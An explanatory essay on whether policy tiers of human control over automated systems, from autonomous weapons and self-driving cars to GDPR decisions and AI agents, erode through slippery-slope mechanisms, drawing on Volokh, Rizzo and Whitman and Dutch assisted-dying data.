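# Do tiers of human control in AI deployment policies erode step by step?

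## What are tiers of human control, and why do policies use them?

A tier of human control is a policy category defined by what a human must do before or while a system acts. Each tier has its own rules. Military policies, road rules, data-protection laws and AI companies' policies all use such tiers. In one tier a person must approve each action, and in another the machine acts while a person only watches. The same machine can fall into either tier depending on how its owner runs it.

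The tier that the Altius 600 and 700 drones fall into depends mostly on how people decide to use them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril, the American defence company that makes it, has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. The Altius is a supervised autonomous weapon if used as advertised, but semi-autonomous under US policy if used as the chief executive described. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, and it needs no special approval from the top of the Pentagon.

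### The loop terms and where they come from

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the consequential action until a human approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual action. Policies also make a separate distinction between "assisted" systems, which help a person who remains responsible for the task, and "autonomous" systems, which perform the task themselves.

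Grading automation by degrees began in underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate remote-controlled submersibles and their mechanical arms, and how an operator and a computer might divide the work. Its scale has ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. In the condensed version that later authors reprint, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The boundary between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls between those two levels. If the human does nothing, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

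Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four. A machine can gather information, analyze it, choose an action, or carry it out, each to a different degree. This matters for any policy that uses one label per system. Two systems may both have a human in the loop whose approval they wait for, but a human who sees only a single recommendation that software has already filtered and ranked decides much less than one who sees raw sensor data.

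The loop terms reached a wide public through the campaign against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reported that people already "often" divided robotic weapons into three categories. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force "only with a human command", on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator "who can override the robots' actions", and out-of-the-loop weapons need no "human input or interaction". The report counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision is so limited that they are in effect out of the loop, a qualification that later users of the terms often drop. It cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but warned that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

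Different fields use different terms for similar levels of human control. A car that steers and brakes while the driver watches has a human on the loop, since the driver does not approve each movement, and road policy calls this driver assistance. A weapon that picks and attacks targets while an operator watches is supervised in much the same way, but Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers such supervised weapons too. The table shows where four fields draw their main line. The road levels are those of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The rule on decisions about people is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks.

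| Field | Less autonomous side | More autonomous side | What the line turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (US policy) | Engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Selects and engages targets itself, with or without a supervisor | Who selects the target |
| Road vehicles (SAE levels) | Levels 0 to 2: the driver must supervise the whole time | Levels 3 to 5: the system does all the driving while engaged | Who has to watch the road |
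| Decisions about people (GDPR) | A person decides with the help of a machine's output | The decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects | Whether a person takes a real part in the decision |
| AI agents (company policies and products) | The agent waits for approval before a consequential action | The agent acts by itself, and the user may be able to interrupt | Whether approval comes before the action |

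### What follows from being in a tier

A tier matters only because of the consequence a policy attaches to it. In US weapons policy, that consequence is senior review. The Department of Defense requires top officials to approve autonomous weapons outside listed exemptions before formal development and again before fielding.

People who work under this rule have mistaken it for a ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives examples. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for counter-drone systems, said that the military had no authority to leave a human out of the loop. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit as "well within our current policies". Both were wrong, because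 the directive contained no such requirement and did not use the phrase "human in the loop". It even expressly exempted some counter-drone uses from review. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

A demanding review can still have nearly the same effect as a ban. Under the original directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met 11 additional requirements, and according to CSIS, no part of the department had tried to obtain those signatures by 2022. CSIS takes this as proof that the process is rigorous. That may be so, but the lack of attempts fits CSIS's other finding just as well, since officers who believe that a policy forbids something do not apply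 for permission to do it.

Elsewhere the consequence is a duty, a prohibition or a shift of liability. A driver using an assistance system has a duty to supervise it. The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent provides a basis, and even then it generally gives the person a right to human intervention. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts liability by providing that the person in the driving seat does not commit an offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is controlling it. A legislature can therefore loosen control by moving the line between tiers or by weakening the consequences of crossing it, for example by replacing a prohibition with a duty to offer an appeal. Comparing only the definitions in two versions of a rule will miss the second kind of change.

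### Why policymakers like tiers

The strictest alternative to tiers is a ban, and Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. A ban needs a definition that covers the weapons people fear but not the ones they accept, and the two are similar. Many countries already had defences that respond automatically to incoming munitions, which Human Rights Watch classed as "precursors". The Israeli Harpy drone is harder to classify. According to CSIS, in its autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks their source with no human in the loop. It has been able to attack radars since the early 1990s. A tiered policy can exempt the missile defences and require a review for something like the Harpy, without settling whether autonomous weapons are acceptable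 in principle. It also leaves room for policymakers to change their minds, which its defenders see as a merit and its critics see as the main problem.

The opposite approach is case-by-case judgment, in which officials weigh each system on its facts. This is slow, and software makes it slower. CSIS asks whether every retraining of a machine-learning model should send a weapon back through senior review, and warns that this could turn an already formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. It proposes that reviewers approve the procedure for retraining and testing once, and specify in advance which new features would require another review. Tiers save effort in the same way, by letting most systems pass under ordinary rules and reserving intensive scrutiny for a few.

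Tiers also hold up fairly well as technology changes, at least in principle, because they are defined by the human's role and not by the technique inside the machine. The 2012 US definitions did not mention machine learning, so they applied to the Harpy's conventional software and to a neural network alike. But they depend on everyone agreeing where "the system" begins and ends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. If only the missile counts, it stays in the lower tier when a person approves a target list drawn up by software, even if that person did little of the choosing.

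### Capability, authorisation and practice

A label such as "human in the loop" can describe what a system is able to do, what its operators are permitted to let it do, or what the human actually does. The Altius, for example, has the capability of an autonomous weapon, but its reported operating procedure is that of a semi-autonomous one. Neither the product description nor the procedure can show how carefully an operator examines each target before approving it.

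Official definitions mix these meanings. The 2012 wording that CSIS quotes defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by purpose, as one that "is intended to only engage" what an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose owner intends it to attack only approved ones, seems to satisfy both definitions. Just Security resolves the overlap by reading the first definition as covering weapons both able and authorised to act alone. This reading is sensible, but it makes the tier depend on a permission that the owner can change.

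How much control a human has over a weapon can depend on how it is used in the field. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Both accounts could be correct, because STM can vouch for its design and instructions but not for how a militia used the drone.

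Separating capability, authorisation and practice is essential to the question of erosion, because human control can shrink through a change in any one of them. A software update can increase capability. Authorisation changes when someone signs a new rule or approves an exception, which usually leaves a document. Practice can change without any decision, as when an operator who has approved a hundred correct suggestions stops checking the next one. If a system already has the capability of the higher tier and only its authorisation keeps it in the lower one, it can move up without new engineering.

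### Bright lines and standards

Policies can define the boundary of a tier with a bright-line rule, which depends on a plain fact, or with a standard, which depends on a judgment such as what is "appropriate". "No strike until an operator has approved this target" is a bright-line rule, like a speed limit. The general requirement in US weapons policy is a standard, like a duty to drive with due care. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left this phrase flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the setting, and Just Security notes that the phrase still has no agreed definition.

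An outsider can check whether someone crossed a bright line, and when, but a bright line is crude, and people can comply with it without serving its purpose. If the rule is that a human must approve every target, an operator who approves each one in half a second has complied. A standard that requires "appropriate judgment" can rule this out, since half a second is hardly enough time to judge. However, the standard's meaning can change with the views of whoever applies it, without any amendment to record the change.

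Many tiers look like clear rules but contain a standard that requires judgment. Under the Pentagon's definition, semi-autonomous weapons may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation or flotilla. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, on the theory that they still belong to the group the commander chose. An officer who decides that they may widens the lower tier without changing the text and sets a precedent for the next officer.

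### Stopping points or steps

Tiers of human control may hold over time, or they may give way through a series of small changes, each making the next more likely. One view is that they hold because engineers, officers and courts can see where permission ends, and anyone who wants to go further has to ask, give reasons and sign the request. On this view, Colonel Pelini's mistake is almost reassuring, since the category restrained people more than its text required.

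The other answer is that tiers are steps that encourage movement toward more automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Sheridan and Verplank's single scale implied that full automation is the goal and that each gain in automation must reduce human control. In his view, the SAE driving levels adopted the same unnecessary trade-off. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman would plot control and automation on separate axes, so that a surgical robot, for instance, can be highly automated and also give the surgeon finer control. His criticism shows that a scale can suggest a direction, but not that any regulator changed a limit because of it. He is also comfortable with gradual change. He praises carmakers for adding features one at a time and expects that such refinement may eventually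 reduce the need for driver control.

So movement to less controlled tiers cannot by itself decide between the two answers. Some policies plan for it through staged authorisation, in which a system moves to a less controlled tier once it meets conditions fixed in advance. Others schedule revisions of the line between tiers. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A yearly review could tighten the line as easily as loosen it. Showing that tiers are steps requires a reason why the first change made the second more likely than it would otherwise have been, not just a list of changes in one direction.

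## By what mechanisms does one legal step make the next more likely?

Legal scholars have described several routes by which one rule can make a later, more extreme rule more likely. Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) gives the fullest catalogue. It defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which someone may find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. B need not follow logically from A, and the slide need not be gradual. Even if there is a sensible line between A and B, the risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators will choose to draw it there.

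One of Volokh's main examples is the claim that registering guns leads to confiscating them. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible. The government would know from the register which houses to search, and the register may also give the police legal grounds to search them. He is less convinced that registration would change how people think about gun ownership or build political momentum. Anyone making a slippery-slope claim therefore has to specify the mechanism, because a slope that is implausible through one mechanism may be quite likely through another.

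His examples come from legislatures, courts and electorates. He thought much of the analysis might also apply to administrative and executive decisions, but he did not examine those closely, and he left the empirical testing to others. Most tiers of human control come from ministries, regulators and companies, so for these tiers his mechanisms are hypotheses that need to be tested in each case.

### Lower costs

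Volokh imagines a city considering video cameras on its street lamps. Among its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras only if the police recycle the tapes quickly and do not use face recognition, and 60% want full surveillance, with archives and face recognition. But 30% of the people who like cameras in either form think they cost too much, so full surveillance would get only 42% of the vote. Limited cameras would get 56%, which he assumes is enough to pass. A few years later, the city has already paid for the cameras, so the cost objection is gone and full surveillance wins with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

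Experience can lower costs too, because a government that has run a modest programme for years has already made its beginner's mistakes.

This mechanism fits human-control tiers well. Moving a human from in the loop to on the loop means paying for a machine that can do the whole job. After that, removing the supervisor costs little and saves a salary. If lower costs are driving the change, the move to no supervision should need little new engineering, and its supporters should point to equipment the organisation already owns. The prediction is weaker where the machine works well only because its supervisor catches its errors, since the organisation would still have to pay to make the machine reliable.

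### Compromises that some people like least

Some voters in Volokh's city would rather have no cameras, but once the city has bought them, they want full value for the money. These voters have multi-peaked preferences: they like both extremes better than the compromise between them. People with single-peaked preferences have one favourite and like other options less the further they lie from it. A compromise is fairly safe if all voters have single-peaked preferences, nobody's opinions change, and neither extreme has a majority, because the moderates can join the radicals to reach it and then join the traditionalists to stay there.

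Even a minority with multi-peaked preferences can upset this. Suppose an electorate must choose among three rules for a machine: a human approves each action (rule 0), a human supervises (rule A), or no human takes part (rule B). The table gives invented numbers.

| Group | Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | B | A | A nominal supervisor is the worst case |
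| 2 | 35% | B | A | 0 | The less human involvement, the better |
| 3 | 35% | A | 0 | B | Supervision is best, but some human must have control |

The electorate starts at 0, and someone proposes A. Groups 2 and 3 both prefer A to 0, so it wins by 70 to 30. Later someone proposes B. It is Group 2's first choice, and Group 1 also votes for it because it thinks a nominal supervisor is worse than none. B wins by 65 to 35. Had B been proposed first, it would have lost by 65 to 35, since Groups 1 and 3 both prefer 0. A could not have passed without Group 3's votes, yet Group 3 ends up with its last choice. If Group 1 had ranked the options 0, A, B, it would have voted with Group 3 the second time, and A would have held by 65 to 35.

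The result depends on voting in sequence and on the order of the votes. If the electorate chooses between 0 and B first, and then between the winner and A, it ends at A. If it chooses between A and B first, and then between the winner and 0, it stays at 0. The slide also depends on voting stopping at B, because another vote between B and 0 would restore human approval by 65 to 35.

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman (2003) discuss the same kind of cycle and point out that it need not repeat, because reversing a policy is often expensive. An army that has dismissed its operators and closed their training school cannot easily return to the old policy. For B to survive in the example, that expense would have to deter about 15% of the electorate.

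Rizzo and Whitman also show that such a sequence can end in a policy few people want. In their hypothetical, 51% of voters prefer generous welfare to the status quo, and a different majority, also 51%, then adds immigration restrictions. Only 2% rank the combination first, and 98% would rather have kept the original policy.

Sequences like these require people who rank the options differently. A single official with Group 1's ranking would never adopt A. But these people do not have to vote together. One office may write a rule for a tier, and another office with different priorities may revise it.

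Volokh gives several reasons why people might like a compromise least, and one is that they hate to see a law flouted. In his example, the public is deciding whether to ban marijuana. Only 50% would support a strictly enforced ban, short of the 55% he assumes a change requires, but 60% support a leniently enforced one. After it passes, 20% of the voters, who would have preferred to keep marijuana legal, decide that open contempt for the law is worse than strict enforcement. With their support, strict enforcement gets 60%.

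This "enforcement need" mechanism would mostly tighten a tier of human control. If a rule requires a human to supervise and the supervisors doze off or look at their phones, people who dislike seeing rules broken will call for alarms, logs and cameras pointed at the supervisors. They would push toward less control only if they preferred repealing the duty to enforcing it.

Unequal treatment is another reason to dislike a compromise. Volokh's example is a school voucher that parents can spend at private secular schools but not at religious ones. Some voters would prefer no vouchers, but once the programme exists they vote to extend it to religious schools because they think excluding those schools is worse. A court might order the same extension on constitutional grounds, even if the legislature was happy with its compromise. In a tiered policy, an exemption for one machine should lead the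 makers of similar machines to ask why theirs get stricter treatment. A request that relies on the earlier exemption and offers little evidence about the new machine would be a sign of this mechanism.

A compromise may also be too much work to administer. American courts allow bans on obscene material, so judges have to decide what is obscene. Volokh says that the Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech protection, partly because the test seemed so hard to administer. A tier that requires officials to judge each system on its facts creates the same kind of burden. As cases pile up, officials will probably start to exempt or refuse whole classes of system. Either rule saves work, so the workload alone is not enough to predict which one they will choose.

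### Changed minds and small changes

Unlike the mechanisms described so far, Volokh's "attitude-altering" mechanism works by changing people's opinions about what is right. Most people lack the time to study most policies, so they treat the fact that a practice is legal as evidence that somebody competent has found it acceptable. They then support new proposals that seem to rest on the same reasoning.

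In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. In 2001 Congress debated similar tracking of e-mail and web addresses. Both sides mostly took the telephone ruling as correct and argued about whether the internet was comparable. But the discussion had lost one of the court's three main reasons, which was that telephone users could hardly expect the numbers they dialled to stay secret because they saw long-distance calls listed on their monthly bills. That reason did not apply to the internet, and Volokh thinks more people might have resisted the analogy if they had remembered the reason.

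A condition such as "while a trained operator watches" could drop out in the same way. People would remember that the government allows machines to choose targets, and forget the condition that made it seem safe. Volokh conjectures that attitudes shift most easily where few people have strong views, where the public trusts the institution, and where the subject seems to call for experts. Automated systems are complex enough to seem to call for experts, but public trust in the institutions that govern them varies.

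A first step can also make the next one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which people chose between two cameras, and half picked the mid-level model over the cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third model, people chose the mid-level camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. By analogy, a machine that acts without supervision looks extreme while every action needs approval. It may look moderate once supervision without approval is normal and someone has proposed machines that also choose their own missions.

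People may also misread the results of the first step. For example, if crime falls after a new gun law because the population is ageing, voters may credit the law and ask for a stricter one. This error is a particular danger with supervised machines, because their safety record depends on both the machine and its supervisors. A year without accidents may mean that the machine is reliable, or that its supervisors kept stopping it in time. Officials who credit the machine alone may remove supervisors who were preventing accidents. Counting how often the supervisors intervened would help to separate the two explanations.

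Small-change tolerance lets a step pass because people think it too minor to oppose, whether or not they approve of it. Volokh suggests that most people would not care much about a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which are rare, and might think anyone who fought hard over it was a bit of an extremist. Journalists would also rather report a novelty than the sixth or seventh step in a series. A committed group can therefore win a sequence of small changes that would have failed as a single proposal. Judges similarly tend to look less hard at a decision that goes slightly beyond a cluster of earlier ones than at one that breaks sharply with them.

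In a policy on human control, this would show up as many minor edits, exceptions and software updates, each too small to trigger a full review. Together they would make a change that the people in charge would have refused if they had seen it all at once. Small steps can also tighten a policy, because they favour whichever side cares more or has the support of trusted institutions. Volokh allows that people sometimes object more to a string of small changes than to one large one.

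### Shifts in power

The first step may change who has influence over the second. Volokh supposes that half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25, so 52.5% of all voters oppose the ban. The legislature then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers. Fewer people buy guns, and over time owners fall to 40% of voters. Opinions within each group stay the same, but 53% of all voters now favour the ban. The first step can also create an interest group that lobbies for the second. If marijuana became legal but advertising it did not, the new industry would have a reason to lobby for advertising and the money to do it.

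When a government allows supervised machines, manufacturers and specialised units may grow up around the new systems and want more of them. There may also be fewer operators whose job is to approve individual actions, and so fewer people with a direct interest in defending that job. If this mechanism is at work, the campaign for the next legal step should include organisations that owe their size or existence to the first.

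Political momentum depends on how strong a movement seems. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady gun-control bill in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association had lost its "aura of invincibility". Volokh explains that legislators can only guess how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they treat the latest result as evidence of a group's strength. If a group has just lost, opposing it again seems less risky. Activists reason the same way and put their time into causes that look winnable.

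If this mechanism is at work, we should see a rush of further proposals after critics of automation lose a public fight, and a lull after they win one. It applies best to public contests. A dispute inside a company may have no visible winner or loser, although staff will still notice whose objections management has overruled.

### Vague words and broad reasons

Much of the older work on slippery slopes dealt with judges and the words they have to apply. Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes*, a 1985 article in the Harvard Law Review, defines the argument in a passage that Rizzo and Whitman quote. A person making the argument concedes that the present case looks harmless and that words can distinguish it from the "danger case", but claims that allowing the first still makes the second more likely. The distinction may fail later, when other people apply the words or the people who wrote them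 are less careful. Volokh quotes Schauer's comparison with people who keep no cigarettes in the house while trying to stop smoking. Imprecise language adds to the danger because it lets an official who dislikes a distinction ignore it while still appearing to follow the rule.

Rizzo and Whitman show how a vague term can gradually come to cover more cases. They place cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for some action and 0 the clearest case against it. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if they lie less than 0.1 apart, and they follow precedent in similar cases. They take the action in a case at 0.95. A case at 0.9 is similar, so they take it there too, and then at 0.85 and 0.8. Eventually they take it at 0.1, close to the clearest case against it. The mistake is to assume that because each case resembles the next, the first must resemble the last.

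The meaning of "approve" could shift in small steps. Suppose an operator who studies a target for a minute has clearly approved the strike. Fifty-five seconds is hardly different from 60, and 50 is hardly different from 55. After 11 cuts of this size the operator has five seconds, though no single cut was large. The direction of the shift depends on the first ruling. If officials had started by ruling that a half-second click is not approval, they could have reasoned from similar cases until they rejected careful reviews as well.

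Besides vagueness, the reasons people give for a rule can make the next step more likely. Rizzo and Whitman call these reasons theories, and a theory usually justifies more than the rule people first used it to defend. In their example, the case for publicly funded schooling comes to support publicly funded school lunches, since a child's health affects learning. Similarly, one reason to let a missile defence system fire without approval is that a human would be too slow, but that reason applies to any battle in which the enemy's machines are fast. A narrower reason, such as that the target is an incoming missile and not a person, would justify much less.

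Drafters cannot make their successors believe the narrow reason they write into a rule. Volokh argues that a later judge may accept that some insults are punishable but see no merit in the limits that an earlier judge set.

According to Rizzo and Whitman, slippage is more likely when decision-makers hold different theories, when the theory they share is vague, and when the wider assumptions of their field do little to restrict new theories. A clear theory can also be hard to apply for lack of data. For example, a policy might allow a machine to act alone whenever it makes fewer serious errors than a person would, but for a new kind of task nobody may know either error rate. Officials would then probably compare each system with the last one they approved, which brings back the chain of similar cases.

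Exceptions can accumulate out of sympathy. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who want to spare a sympathetic party from a harsh rule but also want a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most soft-hearted judge makes an exception, but each exception makes the next less embarrassing. The courts can end up enforcing the rule more weakly than most of the judges would have chosen. Waivers from a human-control rule could spread in the same way, because an official who can cite earlier waivers needs less boldness to grant another.

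### The charge of fallacy

Critical-thinking textbooks usually class the slippery-slope argument as a fallacy. The objection is that if A is good and B is bad, people should adopt A now and refuse B when it comes up, since people who can tell the two apart now will probably still be able to do so then.

Volokh replies that this reasoning uses "we" in two senses. The people who later decide on B may not be the people who adopted A, and they may have different views about where to stop. In the voting example, Group 3 knows exactly where it wants to stop, but it has only 35% of the votes.

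Some critics object that slippery slope arguments treat future decision-makers as people who cannot say no. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people can still refuse, but that earlier decisions may have made refusing harder. Another objection is that if a first step really leads to something bad, then it is a bad decision and should already look like one. They reply that people often overlook distant consequences, and that the purpose of the argument is to point these out.

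The remaining objection is that people who choose B in the future will presumably want it, so today's opinion should not overrule theirs. Rizzo and Whitman respond that a choice can be reasonable in circumstances that it would have been better to avoid. An army without trained operators may have good reasons to buy weapons that need none, but that does not show it was right to let the operators go. People today may also care about which values they or their successors will hold.

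In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette objects to causal slippery-slope arguments on different grounds. He says that they sway people even when the details are vague or missing, and that another, usually better, argument can always replace a sound one. The first point is fair, and Volokh himself says that the bare warning has earned its bad reputation. The second matters less in practice, because once someone has named the mechanism and estimated how likely it is, the argument is an ordinary prediction, and it makes little difference whether people still call it a slippery slope.

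### Experiments on category boundaries

In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) asked 60 psychology students to rate how convincing they found slippery slope arguments, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student read four short scenarios, on subjects such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. Ratings were higher when the researchers made the feared outcome worse, and also when they described a more probable way of reaching it. A sensible person would weigh a risk in the same way, and this counts against the idea that people fall for any slippery slope argument.

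Their other experiment dealt with the boundaries of categories. Another 60 students read about a fictional dispute in Finland over which areas should be protected for having unusually many large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. Some students also read that an area with 194 species had qualified, and others read that an area with 218 had. They then classified a new area with 179 species. Eleven of the 15 students who had read about the area with 194 species said the new one qualified, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the area with 218.

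The remaining students instead rated how convincing they found a slippery-slope argument that protecting the area with 194 or 218 species, depending on the version, would lead to protecting the one with 179. The average rating was 4 in the 194-species version and 2.6 in the 218-species version. The argument was therefore more convincing in the version where the other students' judgments had changed.

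*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) followed this up with three experiments. Arguments were again stronger when the outcome was more probable. They were also stronger when the start and end of the slope were similar and people put them in the same category. In the last experiment, the more confident people were in their classifications, the stronger they found the argument, and the size of this effect depended on how similar the two ends were.

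The classification result is good evidence for the kind of slide that Rizzo and Whitman describe, since a single new case moved the boundary. But it comes from small groups of students who each judged one invented case and had nothing at stake, whereas officials have lawyers, written definitions and reasons to resist. The experiments also don't test the effects of cost, lobbying or momentum. The wider evidence is thin too, as Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, count only a few lines of empirical research into the psychology of slippery-slope thinking.

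### The slippery slope inefficiency

Fear of a slippery slope can do harm even if the later steps never happen. In the voting example, 70% of the electorate prefer supervision to the existing rule. But if Group 3 foresees that adopting A would lead to its last choice, it can vote with Group 1 against A, and the electorate then keeps the existing rule by 65 to 35. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, in which a good middle option fails because some of the people who like it fear what would follow.

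The fear can have this effect even if it is wrong. A parliament might reject a supervised missile defence that could save a ship's crew, because enough members expect it to lead to unsupervised weapons aimed at people. Voters who cannot judge how likely A is to lead to B may go by who supports A. If those supporters are known to want B, opposing A is a reasonable shortcut, though Volokh concedes that the habit can sour public debate. Research that Anderson et al. review also suggests that people judge slippery-slope arguments partly by who makes them.

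Blocking A, the middle option, may increase support for B if the public is convinced that something must be done. The inefficiency shrinks when people have good reason to believe that B will not happen. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right to own guns, if courts would enforce it, could lead some gun owners to accept registration because they would no longer fear confiscation.

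## How can erosion be told apart from justified loosening?

A rule erodes step by step when a series of small changes, each making the next more likely, leaves less human control than the rule originally required. Anyone who says this has happened should be able to show it, because fear of a slippery slope can block useful policies. Two loosening changes in a row are not enough evidence, since the second might well have happened without the first. For example, a government may relax a rule because sensors have improved, then relax it again three years later because an enemy has faster missiles or a new party has taken office.

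### Five kinds of change

Suppose a hospital has automatic drug pumps. A nurse must approve every dose change that a pump proposes, except in emergencies, and a committee must approve each new model of pump. The hospital or its staff could change human control in five ways, each of which could tighten or loosen it.

| Kind of change | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined boundary | Changes under 5% no longer count as dose changes | Changes in timing now count as dose changes too |
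| Wider or narrower exemption | "Emergency" now covers every night shift | "Emergency" now covers only cardiac arrest |
| Thinner or fuller review | One pharmacist replaces the committee | The committee must also see test results |
| Drift in practice | Nurses approve proposals without reading them | Nurses start checking proposals against the patient's chart |
| Replacement at one stroke | The pumps set all doses themselves | The hospital bans automatic pumps |

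Replacement all at once is not step-by-step erosion, because people can see the whole change and oppose it. The other four kinds of change can be step-by-step erosion if one change helps bring about the next. Smaller changes that came before a replacement still need their own entries in the record. Every tightening needs an entry too, because a record of loosening alone will make almost any rule look as if it is eroding.

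### Four questions

Four questions help to separate erosion from other loosening:

- What was the baseline?
- Which way did each change go?
- Was the move planned, with conditions fixed in advance?
- Is there evidence that the first step caused the second?

The baseline should include both the text of the original rule and what people did under it. If the nurses were already approving proposals unread, a new rule that drops their approval removes less control than one would think from comparing the two texts. A single revision can also loosen one part of a rule and tighten another, so each part should be assessed separately.

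Learner drivers are an example of staged authorisation. They drive with a supervisor until they pass a test, and then they drive alone. This does not erode the supervision rule, because the law that requires a supervisor also sets out when a driver no longer needs one. The conditions for removing supervision have to be specific enough that an applicant can fail them, and preferably someone other than the applicant should judge whether they are met. A promise to remove supervision "when the technology is ready" sets no such condition. Staged authorisation can also turn into erosion, for example if too many learners fail and examiners lower the pass mark to clear the queue.

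The people who accepted the first stage of a plan like this could see the later stages and reject the whole plan, which people on a slippery slope cannot do. The plan may still end with much less human control, so it is fair to object that it is just a slippery slope with official approval.

Most loosening follows no such plan, so telling erosion from justified loosening depends largely on evidence about what caused each step. Some first steps make the next one more likely by producing information. For example, a trial of supervised machines may show that they would work well without supervision. This would fit Volokh's broad definition of a slippery slope if someone opposed the second step, but it is also how people learn. A useful check is whether bad results would have stopped the next step, because if officials would have gone ahead whatever the trial showed, the trial was not their reason.

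The best evidence of cause is often a document in which later decision-makers give the earlier step as a reason. Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, describes how the Boston Globe assured readers in a 1989 editorial that a proposed anti-discrimination law would not put Massachusetts on a "slippery slope" to gay marriage. When the state's highest court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in 2003, it based part of its reasoning on the legislature's decision to ban discrimination by sexual orientation. Volokh allows that the link between such steps may still be "temporal and not causal", because changing attitudes could have produced both. Judges can also cite an earlier law to support a decision they would have reached anyway, so a citation doesn't prove cause, though it is stronger evidence than sequence alone.

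### Assisted dying

Assisted dying is a good test case for these questions because researchers have surveyed doctors about it for decades. Euthanasia here means a doctor ending a patient's life at the patient's explicit request. Opponents have long warned that legalising it would lead doctors to end the lives of patients who had not asked. Courts have taken the warning seriously. In 1993 the majority of Canada's Supreme Court upheld a ban on assisted suicide, citing a "worrisome trend" in the Netherlands without giving a source.

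Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, sets out what would prove that legalising voluntary euthanasia leads to non-voluntary euthanasia. The rate of life-ending without a request must have risen after legalisation, and legalisation must have caused the rise. The slide from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia must also be more likely in the Netherlands than in countries that kept their bans. Lewis found that critics had mostly skipped these steps and inferred that legalisation was the cause simply because such deaths occurred.

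Lewis gives the Dutch survey results up to 2001. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports the 2015 results, which van der Heide and van Delden (2017) published in *End-of-Life decisions in the Netherlands over 25 years*. The 2021 percentages can be calculated from the counts in *Deaths by medical end-of-life decision; age, cause of death*, a table from CBS, the Dutch statistics office.

| Year | Euthanasia, share of all deaths | Life-ending without explicit request, share of all deaths |
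|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1995 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 2001 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 5.3% | 0.3% |

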